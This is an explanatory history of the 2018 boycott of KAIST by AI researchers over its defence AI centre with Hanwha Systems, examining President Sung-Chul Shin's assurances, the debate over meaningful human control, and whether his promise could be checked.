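# KAIST President Sung-Chul Shin's assurances and the end of the 2018 boycott

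## The defence AI centre and the demand made of KAIST

KAIST, formerly the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a state-run research university in South Korea. On 20 February 2018 it opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Six weeks later more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced that they would boycott the whole university until its president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Shin answered that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons, and by 9 April the researchers had called off the boycott.

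Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, described KAIST as South Korea's leading research university, ranked 46th in the world by QS, with 60 professors working on AI. Its partner, Hanwha Systems, belongs to the Hanwha Group, a conglomerate that began in 1952 as Korea Explosives Co. Park, in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, reported that Hanwha Systems' business includes guided weapons, electronic warfare, and military command and communication systems for use on land, at sea and in the air. Park noted that KAIST began calling its partner an "IT firm" after the boycott became public.

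### Autonomous weapons and human control

A lethal autonomous weapons system is a weapon that selects and attacks people or objects without a person deciding on the attack. Campaigners and newspapers call it a "killer robot". Diplomats have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, and since November 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The delegations did not settle on a description, even provisionally, until the group's *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. This includes systems for which a person has set the parameters of the target beforehand. It also includes systems used only against objects, so it is wider than the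 popular idea of a killer robot. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stressed at the group's last session, in September 2026, that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

All of this describes a finished weapon, and much of the dispute over KAIST concerns the difference between a finished weapon and its components. A navigation program or image-recognition software is at most one component, and a university laboratory could work on components for years without building anything that fits the description.

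Meaningful human control is the standard that a person must have real control over a weapon's use of force, though the term has no agreed definition. Thousands of AI researchers used the phrase in July 2015, when they called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, interpreted it as covering the "critical functions of identifying, selecting, and engaging targets" and each individual attack.

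*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) distinguishes between two kinds of sentry gun. With a human "in the loop", the gun alerts an operator and waits for the order to fire. With a human "on the loop", the gun picks its target and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can switch it off. A person supervises the gun in both cases, but the second operator has much less control, because they have to notice a mistake and stop it within seconds. A promise to keep "meaningful" control doesn't specify which kind of supervision it guarantees.

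The experts in Geneva have since moved to a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and have attached practical measures to it: limits on the types of target, on the area and duration of an operation and on the number of attacks, plus a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) added that human control is only meaningful if militaries have tested the weapon under realistic conditions and found it predictable. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari reported that delegations still object that the concept is vague and that each of them understands it differently. Shin and his critics had even less guidance in 2018 on what human control required.

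### What the Korea Times reported

Most of the alarm goes back to one newspaper article. In late February 2018, Jun reported in the Korea Times, in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, that Hanwha and KAIST would develop AI for use in military weapons, "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Foreign readers may have seen the story in the South China Morning Post, which reprinted it as *Project launched at Korean institute to develop AI weapons*, the headline one of the boycott's signatories later remembered.

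Jun's concrete information about the centre came largely from a Hanwha public relations official. Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part, and Hanwha would send its own people as the subjects required. The official listed four priority tasks:

- an AI-based command system
- an algorithm for navigating an unmanned submarine
- an AI-based aviation training system
- an AI-based technique for tracking objects

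The partners hoped to complete all four by the end of the year, a schedule more believable for software than for a weapon.

Between the staffing figures and this list, Jun explained that "AI arms" would "search for and eliminate targets without human control". Examples would include a missile that adjusts its own speed and altitude and detects enemy radar in flight, unmanned submarines with AI on board, and armed quadcopters. Jun did not attribute any of these weapons to the centre. Of these examples, only submarines also appear on the official's list, where the task was navigation.

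Later writers conflated the two. Hsu, in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, wrote that the joint project could include the missile, the submarines and the quadcopters. In the press release ending the boycott, reproduced in Conn's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (2018), the organisers joined Jun's opening sentence to the general definition, so that KAIST appeared to be developing weapons that kill without human control. According to the Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), Toby Walsh, the professor of AI at the University of New South Wales who organised the boycott, said he had been told that the centre had four autonomous weapons projects under way, one of them a submarine. The number and the submarine both match Hanwha's list of tasks, so Walsh's informant was probably describing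 the same four items in more alarming terms.

Still, careless reading explains only part of the suspicion. According to Park, the partners had announced in a press release that they were entering the global competition to develop autonomous arms, and Chang Si-kweon, the chief executive of Hanwha Systems, had spoken of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". KAIST's own announcement was milder. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted KAIST as saying that the centre would "contribute to research on national defense incorporating artificial intelligence", with projects that included "AI-based command and decision systems" and "smart object tracking and recognition technology". KAIST later removed its news item about the opening ceremony from its website, and Park could not find out why.

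Two of those tasks are close to the decision to attack. A machine that finds its own targets has to recognise and track objects, and a person or machine uses a command system to choose among those targets. But a rescue drone also has to recognise and track objects. This is a common problem with dual-use research, whose results can serve both civilian and military purposes, or both harmless and harmful ones. The evidence available in March 2018 clearly showed that the centre was working on military AI, some of it useful for targeting, but none of the four tasks Jun described amounted to a weapon that would kill on its own.

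### The charges against Hanwha

Hanwha's record made a benign reading of the centre harder to accept. In the press release that closed the boycott, the organisers wrote that Hanwha Systems built cluster munitions as well as "a fully autonomous weapon", the SGR-A1 sentry robot, and that Norway had excluded Hanwha from its $380 billion fund on ethical grounds. Each claim has some basis, but in each the organisers were unclear about which company had done what.

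Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter many small bomblets over an area. More than 100 states have signed a convention that bans them, but South Korea has not. The Council on Ethics, an advisory body to Norway's government pension fund, screened companies for such weapons. Its *Recommendation* (2007) quotes a letter in which Hanwha Corporation acknowledged making rocket munitions that "can be classified as cluster/cargo munitions". The company added that it supplied its munitions only to the Korean government, for self-defence. Norway's Ministry of Finance announced Hanwha's exclusion from the fund in January 2008, in *One producer of cluster munitions and two producers of nuclear weapons excluded* (2008).

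Hanwha Systems made the same defence. A spokesman told Park that the munitions came from the group's holding company, Hanwha Corporation, and not from Hanwha Systems. The Norwegian documents confirm this, but it is unclear how much the distinction should have reassured anyone, since the holding company was still in the business at the time. The peace organisation PAX, in a profile that draws on company pages viewed in October 2018, reported that Hanwha had neither refuted the information nor said publicly that it would stop. Hanwha Corporation spun off its cluster munitions business in November 2020, according to the Norwegian pension company KLP (2025), and Norway lifted the fund's exclusion in 2021 on the advice of its Council on Ethics.

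The charge about the sentry gun is weaker. The SGR-A1 is a robot with cameras, heat and motion detectors and a machine gun, designed to guard the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Velez-Green names Samsung Techwin as its maker. The link to Hanwha comes from a later change of name. Best Practice AI's *Hanwha Aerospace supply Korean military with SGR-A1 autonomous sentry gun* identifies Hanwha Aerospace as the former Samsung Techwin, which would make the gun the product of a sister company.

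Sources disagree about whether the gun is autonomous. Velez-Green cites several reports that it can select and fire on intruders with a human only on the loop, but also notes Samsung Techwin's public denials that it can fire automatically, and concludes that nobody outside can be sure. Human Rights Watch (2012), which opposes such weapons, called it a "precursor" to a fully autonomous weapon because it fires if a human gives the command. The organisers went further and called it "fully autonomous" without qualification.

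### From private letters to a public boycott

Critics first raised their concerns privately, in a letter of 5 March 2018 from Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, to South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha. Wareham, who copied the letter to Shin, asked whether the centre's systems would be weaponised and what was behind reports that it intended to develop fully autonomous weapons. She also reminded the government that in 2015 its diplomats had told a UN meeting that they were "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control". A KAIST representative had given a presentation at the 2016 meeting, so the university was almost certainly familiar with the subject already.

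Walsh wrote to Shin as well, in a personal capacity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the signatories, told Hsu that neither Walsh nor the Campaign had received a reply "as far as I know". Russell said that Walsh waited two weeks, then proposed a boycott and asked colleagues to sign. Russell was describing other people's correspondence, but his account is consistent with the signatories' statement at the time that they had sought assurances and not received them. Russell also wrote to Steve Kang, a former president of KAIST. Kang apparently knew nothing of the contract, which the university had signed after he left office.

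The boycott letter is dated March 2018, and the organisers released it on 4 April. In it, Walsh and colleagues pledged to boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president gave assurances that the centre "will not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". For example, they would not visit KAIST, host visitors from it or contribute to any research project involving it.

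The boycott was broad enough to affect a KAIST chemist hoping to visit a signatory's university as much as anyone at the centre, but the signatories' demand was narrow. Shin could end the boycott without closing the centre, giving up the contract with Hanwha Systems or abandoning military AI. The signatories asked for a promise about one centre and one class of weapon, which they defined by a standard that nobody had made precise. They did not ask for evidence that would let outsiders verify that KAIST was keeping its word.

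The letter's force came from its signatories. Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, pioneers of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, signed it. So did Russell, Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland, Zoubin Ghahramani at Cambridge and Zhi-Hua Zhou at Nanjing. Nobody on the list gave a South Korean affiliation. Cuthbertson (2018), in *Artificial intelligence researchers boycott South Korean university*, counted 57 signatories, while the organisers' closing press release and the Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) gave 56. The posted list has 57 names, including Walsh's, so the lower figure may leave him out as the organiser.

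The timing was at least partly deliberate. The UN expert group was due to meet in Geneva on Monday 9 April, five days after the release. By then 22 states had called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, and Wareham had already asked South Korea to use that meeting to explain how it would keep humans in control. In a statement that Conn quotes, Walsh hoped the boycott would "add urgency to the discussions".

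## What Shin promised and how KAIST defended its research

Shin answered within hours of the boycott letter's release. He denied that KAIST intended to develop lethal autonomous weapons and promised that it would not research autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. He did not offer to close the centre or end the contract with Hanwha Systems.

### How the statement came out

Times Higher Education printed Shin's reply on 4 April, the day the organisers released their letter. Reuters had not yet reached KAIST or Hanwha Systems, so its first report, published in Gulf Times as *Researchers to boycott South Korean university*, quoted Shin from the magazine. Shin also prepared a statement in response to a query from ScienceInsider, the news service of the journal Science, according to its article *South Korean university's AI work for defense contractor draws boycott* (2018).

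On Thursday 5 April KAIST issued a public statement, which The Korea Herald's *Korea's KAIST rebuts global boycott over alleged contribution to development* quoted at some length. KAIST told the newspaper that it had also emailed its position to the signatories, and that some had thanked it for the clarification. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a signatory, confirmed receiving a letter from Shin in a BBC report, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished as *University boycotted over killer robots*. The sentence Park quoted from these letters is the same denial Shin gave the press.

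None of these reports prints the whole statement, and they don't all quote the same sentences. Shin's firmest promise, about research "counter to human dignity", appears in the Times Higher Education and a later Reuters report in the Taipei Times. It isn't in The Korea Herald's article of 5 April, where Shin follows his remark about human rights with a milder statement that KAIST "has strived to conduct research for better serving the world". Shin may have written one long text that editors cut differently, or slightly different texts for different recipients. Either way, KAIST stood by the firmer promise. Sohn reported it as the university's pledge in *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST* on 9 April. All the quotations are in English. If Shin wrote a Korean original, it might clear up some of the odder phrasing.

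Shin presented the statement as a repetition, saying he wanted to "reaffirm" KAIST's position and "stress once again" what the centre was for. But the signatories had received no earlier assurance, and Walsh told ScienceInsider that KAIST was publicly committing itself to meaningful human control "for the first time".

### KAIST's case

KAIST officials defended the centre by its purpose, telling ScienceInsider that the research was meant to improve existing defence systems. The partners' earlier descriptions mostly fit this account. According to The Guardian's *AI experts call for boycott over 'killer robots' project* (2018), Shin said at the February opening that the centre would "provide a strong foundation for developing national defence technology". Hanwha's website gave the goal as faster research on defence and AI through a partnership between industry and a university. Armed forces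 already had command systems, navigation software and flight trainers, and improving a flight trainer does not make it a weapon. On this account, the alarm came from the partners' press release about "autonomous arms" and from the newspapers, and had little to do with the research itself.

KAIST could also point out that its critics accepted military AI in principle. Walsh told Reuters that robots had many good military uses, such as clearing minefields. In its letter of 5 March, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said it understood South Korea's wish to protect soldiers with robots, for instance when removing improvised explosive devices. If the critics objected to only one class of weapon, KAIST answered their main charge by denying that it worked on that class.

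I think the weak point in this defence is the phrase "existing defence systems", which covers weapons as well as trainers.

Missiles and guns are also existing systems, and better tracking software could let them do more without an operator. KAIST's account therefore rules out building a new killer robot more clearly than it rules out giving an existing weapon more autonomy.

Shin also wrote that KAIST valued human rights and ethical standards "to a very high degree". Some evidence besides his word supports this. Jun (2018), in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*, reported that a KAIST group working on emotionally intelligent dialogue systems had studied the ethics of AI since December 2016, more than a year before the defence centre opened. In June 2018 the university announced an ethics subcommittee under its AI institute, and it invited Walsh to speak at a workshop on 21 June. UnBias'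 *KAIST workshop on Taiming AI* (2018), a notice from a British research project on algorithmic bias, lists Walsh among the speakers at what became a public forum attended by Korean journalists.

KAIST invited the organiser of the boycott to lecture on autonomous weapons ten weeks after it ended, which is a fairly good sign of openness. The subcommittee is weaker evidence, because Jun described its task as studying ethical questions and did not mention any power to review the work with Hanwha. KAIST's AI institute displays a code of ethics on its web page, but the two research centres listed there work on digital companions and machine learning, and the defence centre is not listed.

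### The wording of the assurance

Shin's best-known statement is that KAIST "does not have any intention" of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". He was describing what the university intended in April 2018, and the statement would still have been true when he wrote it if KAIST had changed its plans two years later. Intention is also a poor test for research on components, because an engineer can improve object tracking with no weapon in mind and still produce something that a weapon needs. The denial is broad in one respect, though, because Shin attached no condition about human control to it.

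Shin went further, promising that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", and he counted work on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control" as research of that kind. This promise covers future research, so KAIST could break it, and critics could hold the university to it. It is also broader than the signatories' demand, which concerned only the centre. It applies to research anywhere in KAIST, including work done well before anyone develops a weapon. Shin did not explain who would decide whether a project was counter to human dignity, or how.

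The promise does not rule out AI weapons that have meaningful human control. A gun that finds its own targets but waits for a soldier's order to fire would probably be compatible with it. Sohn's article described KAIST as having given an assurance that "AI-based weapons would not be developed", which is much more than Shin promised. TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* understated the promise by reporting only that KAIST had "no plans" to develop weapons without meaningful human control, which is a statement of present intent rather than a commitment.

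Shin took the phrase "lacking meaningful human control" word for word from the boycott letter, so his promise gave the signatories the assurance they had requested but was as vague as their request. According to ScienceInsider, people often take "meaningful human control" to mean that a person has a hand on the trigger. That interpretation would make the promise strict enough to exclude a sentry gun that fires by itself while an operator watches, but a looser one might allow it. New Atlas, a technology news site, expected the UN experts to work on the meaning of the phrase at their meeting the following week.

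Conn and The Korea Herald both carried Shin's statement that the centre's "research activities do not target individual attacks", which is the hardest part of his assurance to interpret. He may have meant that the research was not aimed at attacks on individual people, in which case the statement does not cover weapons meant for vehicles or buildings. Or he may have meant that the research had nothing to do with carrying out any particular attack. In its letter of 5 March, copied to Shin, the Campaign asked how South Korea would keep human control "over individual attacks", which gives the second meaning some support. A garbled answer to that request would explain the odd wording, though this is a guess. Either way, the statement is too unclear to add much to the rest of the assurance.

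All of these promises are KAIST's. Shin said that the centre, which the university ran jointly with Hanwha Systems, did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons, but he could not commit the company to anything. The press reports include no matching promise from Hanwha Systems. The company could take an algorithm from the centre, finish the work in its own laboratories and build it into a weapon. KAIST would still have kept the letter of its promise, as long as its own research had complied with it.

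Shin's description of the division of labour makes this gap more important. KAIST, he wrote, would be "responsible for educating the researchers and providing consultation". He evidently offered this as reassurance, since a consultant is less directly involved in a weapon than its builder. But a promise about KAIST's own research covers less of the centre's work if KAIST has a smaller part in it. The description is also hard to reconcile with what a Hanwha official told Jun in February, that 25 KAIST researchers would take part. The Guardian quoted a plan for "exchanging research manpower" between the partners, which also suggests more than advice.

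### Two lists of projects

KAIST's online announcement of the opening named four projects. The Campaign linked to the page on 5 March, and KAIST had removed it by the first week of April. ScienceInsider and The Guardian preserved the wording of the list, which differs from the list in Shin's statement.

| KAIST's web page, February 2018 | Shin's statement, April 2018 |
|---|---|
| Command and decision systems | Not mentioned |
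| Navigation for very large unmanned submarines | Unmanned navigation |
| Aircraft training systems | Aviation training systems |
| Object tracking and recognition | Not mentioned |
| Not mentioned | Efficient logistical systems |

Shin's list omits the two projects closest to the decision to attack. It still includes navigation but no longer mentions the submarine, which had particularly worried Walsh. Logistics is new, though Shin may have meant part of the command system, since commanders also direct supplies.

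Shin's list was most likely a partial summary of an unchanged programme. He did not present it as complete or announce that any project had ended. The centre was six weeks old, and Hanwha had hoped to finish all four original tasks by the end of the year. Park, writing after Shin's statement came out, still gave those four as the centre's major tasks. A reader who knew only the statement would probably have had a milder picture of the research than KAIST's own web page had given.

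Reuters' reports provide some support for the same conclusion. In the Taipei Times version, which includes KAIST's reply to the boycott, "the university said" that the centre would focus on the original four projects. But in the earlier Gulf Times version, Reuters attributed the same list to the partners at the opening in February, so the later report may have repeated old information rather than reporting a new confirmation.

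### What KAIST did not give up

On the Thursday it issued Shin's statement, KAIST said that it would continue to cooperate with Hanwha Systems and to research defence technologies. The line above Park's article, that KAIST had vowed to develop "AI weapons", overstates this decision. The decision was compatible with the signatories' demand, as Russell acknowledged when he told Hsu that the statement was the best they could hope for "short of repudiating the contract itself".

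After the boycott, KAIST called its partner an "IT firm." The label has a little truth in it, because much of the company's business was electronics, but that business included military equipment. Jun's February article mentions a radar that the company was developing for South Korea's next fighter aircraft.

Besides working with Hanwha, KAIST also partnered with the South Korean army. In March 2018, while Walsh was waiting for an answer, the university and the army signed a memorandum of understanding to establish what Park called "advanced combat development systems". KAIST's relationship with Hanwha Systems outlasted the dispute. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* reported that the two signed a further agreement on AI research and training in 2020. The head of KAIST's graduate school of AI welcomed the agreement as a contribution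 to the school's research.

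## Why the signatories accepted, and who objected

The signatories ended the boycott five days after announcing it. By then KAIST had confirmed that it would keep working with Hanwha Systems and had not publicly added to Shin's first assurance.

### From 4 to 9 April

Walsh's first reaction, on Wednesday 4 April, was mixed. He told Times Higher Education that he had been seeking clarity about the centre since early March and that KAIST's reply left "some questions unanswered". In the Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times, he called the quick response a success and credited KAIST with "two significant concessions", agreeing not to develop autonomous weapons and to ensure meaningful human control. He added that he had to speak to all the signatories before he could call off the boycott.

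One of Walsh's doubts was whether anyone could keep meaningful control of an uncrewed submarine while it was underwater and unable to communicate. An operator can watch a sentry gun and switch it off, but without a link to the submarine, a crew ashore could only set its targets and limits in advance. The centre's task was navigation, so the problem would arise only if someone armed the vessel. Still, Shin's statement mentioned only "unmanned navigation" and did not address the problem.

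On Thursday 5 April, KAIST published Shin's statement and wrote to the signatories. Noel Sharkey welcomed the letter in BBC News' *South Korean university boycotted over 'killer robots'*, but said the signatories would need "a little time" to discuss KAIST's relationship with Hanwha. A KAIST spokesman told Park that Walsh had replied to Shin without confirming whether he would stop the boycott.

Walsh announced on Monday 9 April that the signatories had rescinded the boycott, and Sohn reported that KAIST announced the news the same day. The closing press release, which Conn reproduced, justified the decision with two sentences from Shin that had been in the press since the previous week. Shin may have told Walsh more in private, but the organisers did not mention it or explain what had become of the unanswered questions.

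The UN experts began their meeting in Geneva that same Monday, and Walsh was going there at the invitation of Human Rights Watch, according to Defence Connect, an Australian defence news site. A clear promise from a leading university was more useful to him there than an unfinished argument about submarines, which may have encouraged a quick settlement, though none of the signatories gave this as a reason.

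News outlets disagreed on whether this was a boycott or only the threat of one. BBC News treated it as in force, while Times Higher Education still called it a "threatened boycott" when reporting its end. *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University* (Meyer, 2018) begins by reporting that the experts had announced a boycott, despite its headline. The letter supports calling it a boycott, because the signatories declared that they would refuse all collaboration until Shin gave his assurances. Shin answered so quickly that the boycott had little time to hurt anyone, and the press reports don't mention any signatory cancelling a visit or project.

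### The case for accepting

The simplest argument for ending the boycott was that Shin had met its condition. The signatories had asked for an assurance about one centre, and Shin gave it in their own words and extended it to the whole university. If they had then insisted on ending the contract, they would have changed their terms after KAIST had met them, and the next university to receive such a letter would have had less reason to answer it.

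"Our action was an overnight success," Walsh said in the statement that New Atlas printed, and he took it as proof that the scientific community has power when it speaks out. He said he had sought assurances privately for a month, but the boycott got them "very publicly and very clearly" in a day. He had a point about publicity, since journalists, students and KAIST staff can quote a public promise back to the university, which they couldn't do with a private letter to Walsh.

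Yoshua Bengio was satisfied for the time being, according to Hsu. He had signed because he thought machines have no understanding of moral values, so a human should be in the loop "in a significant way" wherever someone's life or dignity is at stake. He applied this to decisions about keeping people in jail as well. He was also willing to use boycotts again, even if they sometimes failed, because their most important side effect was educating people, governments and organisations about the moral side of AI. If public education is the aim, the boycott was worth declaring almost regardless of what KAIST did next, which makes Bengio's argument hard to refute but unhelpful for judging what happened at the centre.

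Stuart Russell was more guarded. He thought the statement was the best the signatories could hope for, short of KAIST repudiating the contract, and he expected them to keep watching the university. The signatories never asked KAIST to give up the contract, so nobody knows whether the university would have refused.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a study of how AI researchers have influenced companies and governments, uses a definition of bargaining power under which a side is strong if a breakdown in talks would harm its opponent a lot and itself little. The signatories would lose little by giving up visits to KAIST. KAIST could easily satisfy them by publishing a statement, but breaking with Hanwha Systems would have been expensive. Demanding that break would most likely have led to a long boycott, with real damage to researchers on both sides and no certain result.

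### How Human Rights Watch used the episode

On 9 April Human Rights Watch told the delegates in Geneva that it was "appropriate and useful" for the issue to have made headlines just before they met. The organisation cited the KAIST boycott and a protest by thousands of Google employees against an AI project for the US military as examples of the "revulsion and repugnance" that fully autonomous weapons provoke. It connected this revulsion to the Martens Clause, a principle of the law of war based on humanity and the "dictates of the public conscience". It argued that under the clause states should not develop weapons that offend against either, and urged them to conclude a ban by the end of 2019.

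The boycott is fairly good evidence of what prominent AI researchers thought, but much weaker evidence of the public conscience. Human Rights Watch also understated what the researchers had done. It said they had told KAIST they would boycott it if it developed lethal autonomous weapons. The letter actually began the boycott immediately, based on a suspicion, and KAIST had to give assurances to end it.

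The speech also helps explain why campaigners could be content with Shin's wording. Human Rights Watch argued that requiring meaningful human control is the same as banning lethal autonomous weapons, "if the human control is truly meaningful". If that is right, Walsh's two concessions were the same concession put in two ways, and a promise of human control already excluded everything the campaigners wanted to ban. But this depends on what counts as meaningful control. *Report on Activities*, Wareham's (2018) account of the Geneva meeting, noted that the chair's summary still called for the concept to be "further elaborated and clarified". Campaigners could read a strict standard into Shin's promise, but KAIST had not agreed to it.

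### Arkin's objection

Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought boycotting all of KAIST was "a bit extreme" when only one laboratory was doing the research. Matthew Hutson reported the remark in Science, and Crowder (2018) cited it in a short article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Arkin's objection has some force, because most people at the university had no part in the centre and no say over the contract. The case for a boycott also depends on the system being developed. A flight trainer would hardly justify one, since plenty of universities elsewhere do comparable work for their armed forces, but an armed submarine that chose its own targets might well do so. The signatories did not name any system in their letter. They relied on the Korea Times' general description of "autonomous arms", so they boycotted the whole university before they could identify the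 weapon they objected to.

Russell normally had "misgivings" about boycotts, but he told Hsu that this one was "appropriate" because the AI research community had already shown broad public agreement against lethal autonomous weapons. He rejected the view that scientists should leave political matters to politicians, and compared the researchers' responsibility to that of doctors, who have a strict policy against taking part in executions.

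This answers the worry that a few famous professors were imposing their private politics on colleagues, but it doesn't really answer Arkin. Researchers can agree that a weapon is wrong and still disagree about whether a particular centre is building it, or whether a boycott should extend to people in other departments. The comparison with doctors has the same problem, because a doctor who refuses to attend an execution withholds help only from the execution, while the signatories also withheld help from colleagues who had nothing to do with weapons.

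Crowder replied to Arkin more directly, writing that Arkin might have a point but that the UN meetings would probably accomplish little, and "perhaps only extreme actions" could slow the development of killer robots. The forecast about the meetings was about right. Wareham recorded that the states took no formal decisions that week, and that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law. But slow diplomacy justifies a boycott only if the boycott slows the development of the weapons.

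A better defence of the boycott's breadth is that a boycott of the defence laboratory alone would have put little pressure on KAIST, since few of the signatories can have been planning to work with a laboratory that was six weeks old. Shin could speak for the university, and a threat to all its collaborations gave him a reason to do so. He could also end the boycott with a single statement. Arkin's objection would be much stronger if the boycott had lasted a year and harmed unrelated projects and students who had no part in the decision.

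### What the boycott achieved

The order of events is good evidence that public pressure forced a public commitment. Walsh had asked privately for about a month without receiving any assurance. After he and his colleagues went public, Shin answered within about a day. The letter of 5 March is weaker evidence of this than Russell's account suggests, because the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots addressed its questions to the foreign minister and only copied Shin in.

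According to Times Higher Education, KAIST issued its denial after the magazine contacted it, so the university may have been reacting to the prospect of bad publicity as much as to the loss of collaborators. However, the newspaper stories about AI weapons in February had not drawn a comparable statement from Shin. The names on the letter most likely explain the difference. Belfield attributes AI researchers' influence largely to high demand for a limited supply of talent, and a university that wants to compete in AI has good reason to stay on good terms with people like Hinton and Bengio.

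It is much harder to show that the boycott changed any research. Walsh treated the speed of KAIST's reply as a sign of the researchers' power, but the speed could be explained at least as well if KAIST had never planned to build such a weapon and lost nothing by ruling it out. KAIST could hardly have renegotiated a project with Hanwha Systems within hours, and it did not announce that it had ended one.

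Discover magazine's headline for Hsu's article, that the threat had "terminated" a killer robot project, is therefore wrong, or at least unsupported by the article. Hsu reported a statement by Shin and the end of the boycott, but no cancelled project. The word "terminated" was probably a pun, since the picture above the text comes from *Terminator 2*. Writers sympathetic to the boycott were more careful. Belfield, Wareham and Human Rights Watch all wrote that KAIST or its president had clarified the university's position, which does not imply that it gave anything up. Google made a bigger concession to its employees. After 3,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a military AI project, the company announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, as Belfield recounts.

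People who accepted that KAIST had made a commitment still disagreed about its content. In the New Atlas statement, Walsh said KAIST had agreed to ensure meaningful human control of "any AI-based weapon that will be developed", which assumes that someone may develop one. His version is much closer to Shin's text than Sohn's in the Korea Herald, which ruled out AI-based weapons entirely, but Walsh also overstated the promise. Shin's promise covered only KAIST's own research, so it could not ensure human control over whatever Hanwha Systems might build later.

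Walsh also hoped to influence other universities. In the launch statement printed by Defence Connect, he said that any university planning a similar laboratory "needs to think again". Hsu expected many of them to think twice, but neither gave an example of one that did. A university studying the case might as easily have concluded that it could open and keep a military AI centre if it published a suitable promise early.

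There is just as little sign that the boycott affected governments. Wareham noted that it attracted media interest before the Geneva meeting, and that the number of states calling for a ban rose from 22 to 26 during the meeting, when Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined. She did not credit the boycott with any of these additions, and South Korea, which attended, was not among the 26. China told the campaign that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. Shin's promise went further, because it ruled out the research.

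## Whether the promise could be checked, and KAIST's defence work since

Some signatories accepted Shin's assurance without being sure KAIST would keep it. Stuart Russell told Hsu that many of them wanted to "keep an eye on the work done at KAIST" to see whether the declaration had meaning, but he did not explain how they would do this. A professor in Berkeley or Sydney could read KAIST's papers and follow the Korean press, but had no right to see a contract, a test report or any of the centre's software.

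A columnist in The Washington Times (2018) wrote on 12 April that "suspicions linger", because the academics would not have called for a boycott unless they believed killer robots were being developed, and nobody was better placed to know. The columnist overrated the academics' knowledge of the centre, since they had learned about it largely from a newspaper report.

### The submarine

Toby Walsh raised a more specific doubt about how anyone could control a submarine that was submerged and out of contact. He repeated it in his Gulf News article, *It's not too late to save the world from killer robots*.

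Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an unmanned submarine has to steer itself for long periods whatever its job is. Its navigation program must estimate the vessel's position without satellite signals, plan a route and avoid obstacles. Suppose the centre had finished such a program. At least three kinds of vessel could use it:

- A survey craft would follow a search pattern over the seabed and bring back measurements.
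- A remotely commanded weapon would travel to a waiting position, come up for orders, and fire only after an officer had chosen the target.
- An autonomous weapon would travel to the same position, compare the ships it detected with a stored description, and launch a torpedo without asking anyone.

The navigation program could be identical in all three. The two weapons differ in separate software that determines whether the vessel waits for an order, and Hanwha Systems or the navy could write that software years after KAIST had finished its part. An inspector who read every line of the navigation code would learn almost nothing about which vessel would carry it.

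Walsh wrote in Gulf News that an algorithm for identifying, tracking and avoiding pedestrians "can easily be changed to identify, track and target combatants". He proposed banning the weapons but not the technology, as governments had banned chemical weapons without banning chemistry. That approach makes sense for a treaty about finished weapons but helps less with a promise about research, because harmless and harmful uses look most alike at the research stage.

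KAIST would arguably have broken Shin's promise if it had knowingly written the navigation program for a submarine that would choose its own targets, but navigation work alone would not have broken it. The best evidence would therefore be about the program's purpose: who ordered it, what the contract required, and which vessel the engineers tested it on.

### What the published terms left out

Walsh and colleagues had asked only for assurances, and neither Shin's published statements nor the organisers' closing press release included a way to check them. Nobody outside KAIST gained the right to inspect the centre. KAIST did not commit to reporting on its projects, and the two sides did not agree on a definition of meaningful human control. The signatories could impose no penalty short of another boycott.

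A new boycott would have been a clumsy way to enforce the promise. Walsh would have had to persuade dozens of colleagues again, with evidence that nobody had the job of collecting. A boycott would also have been far too severe a response to a small doubt, such as whether an object-tracking project was drifting towards targeting. KAIST could have dealt with such doubts much better, and with little effort, by agreeing to answer written questions within a month.

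The renewed contacts allowed some informal monitoring. Times Higher Education reported that the signatories would "once again visit and host researchers from KAIST". Visitors often hear what their colleagues are working on, but few AI professors would have had a reason to visit the defence centre, and its staff may not have been free to discuss a contract with an arms company.

A promise can have value without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban includes compliance measures. The boycott letter had cited blinding lasers as a precedent. The comparison is limited, though, because a blinding laser leaves injured people as evidence of its use, and research on a navigation program leaves no comparable evidence.

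### Why inspecting the software would not settle it

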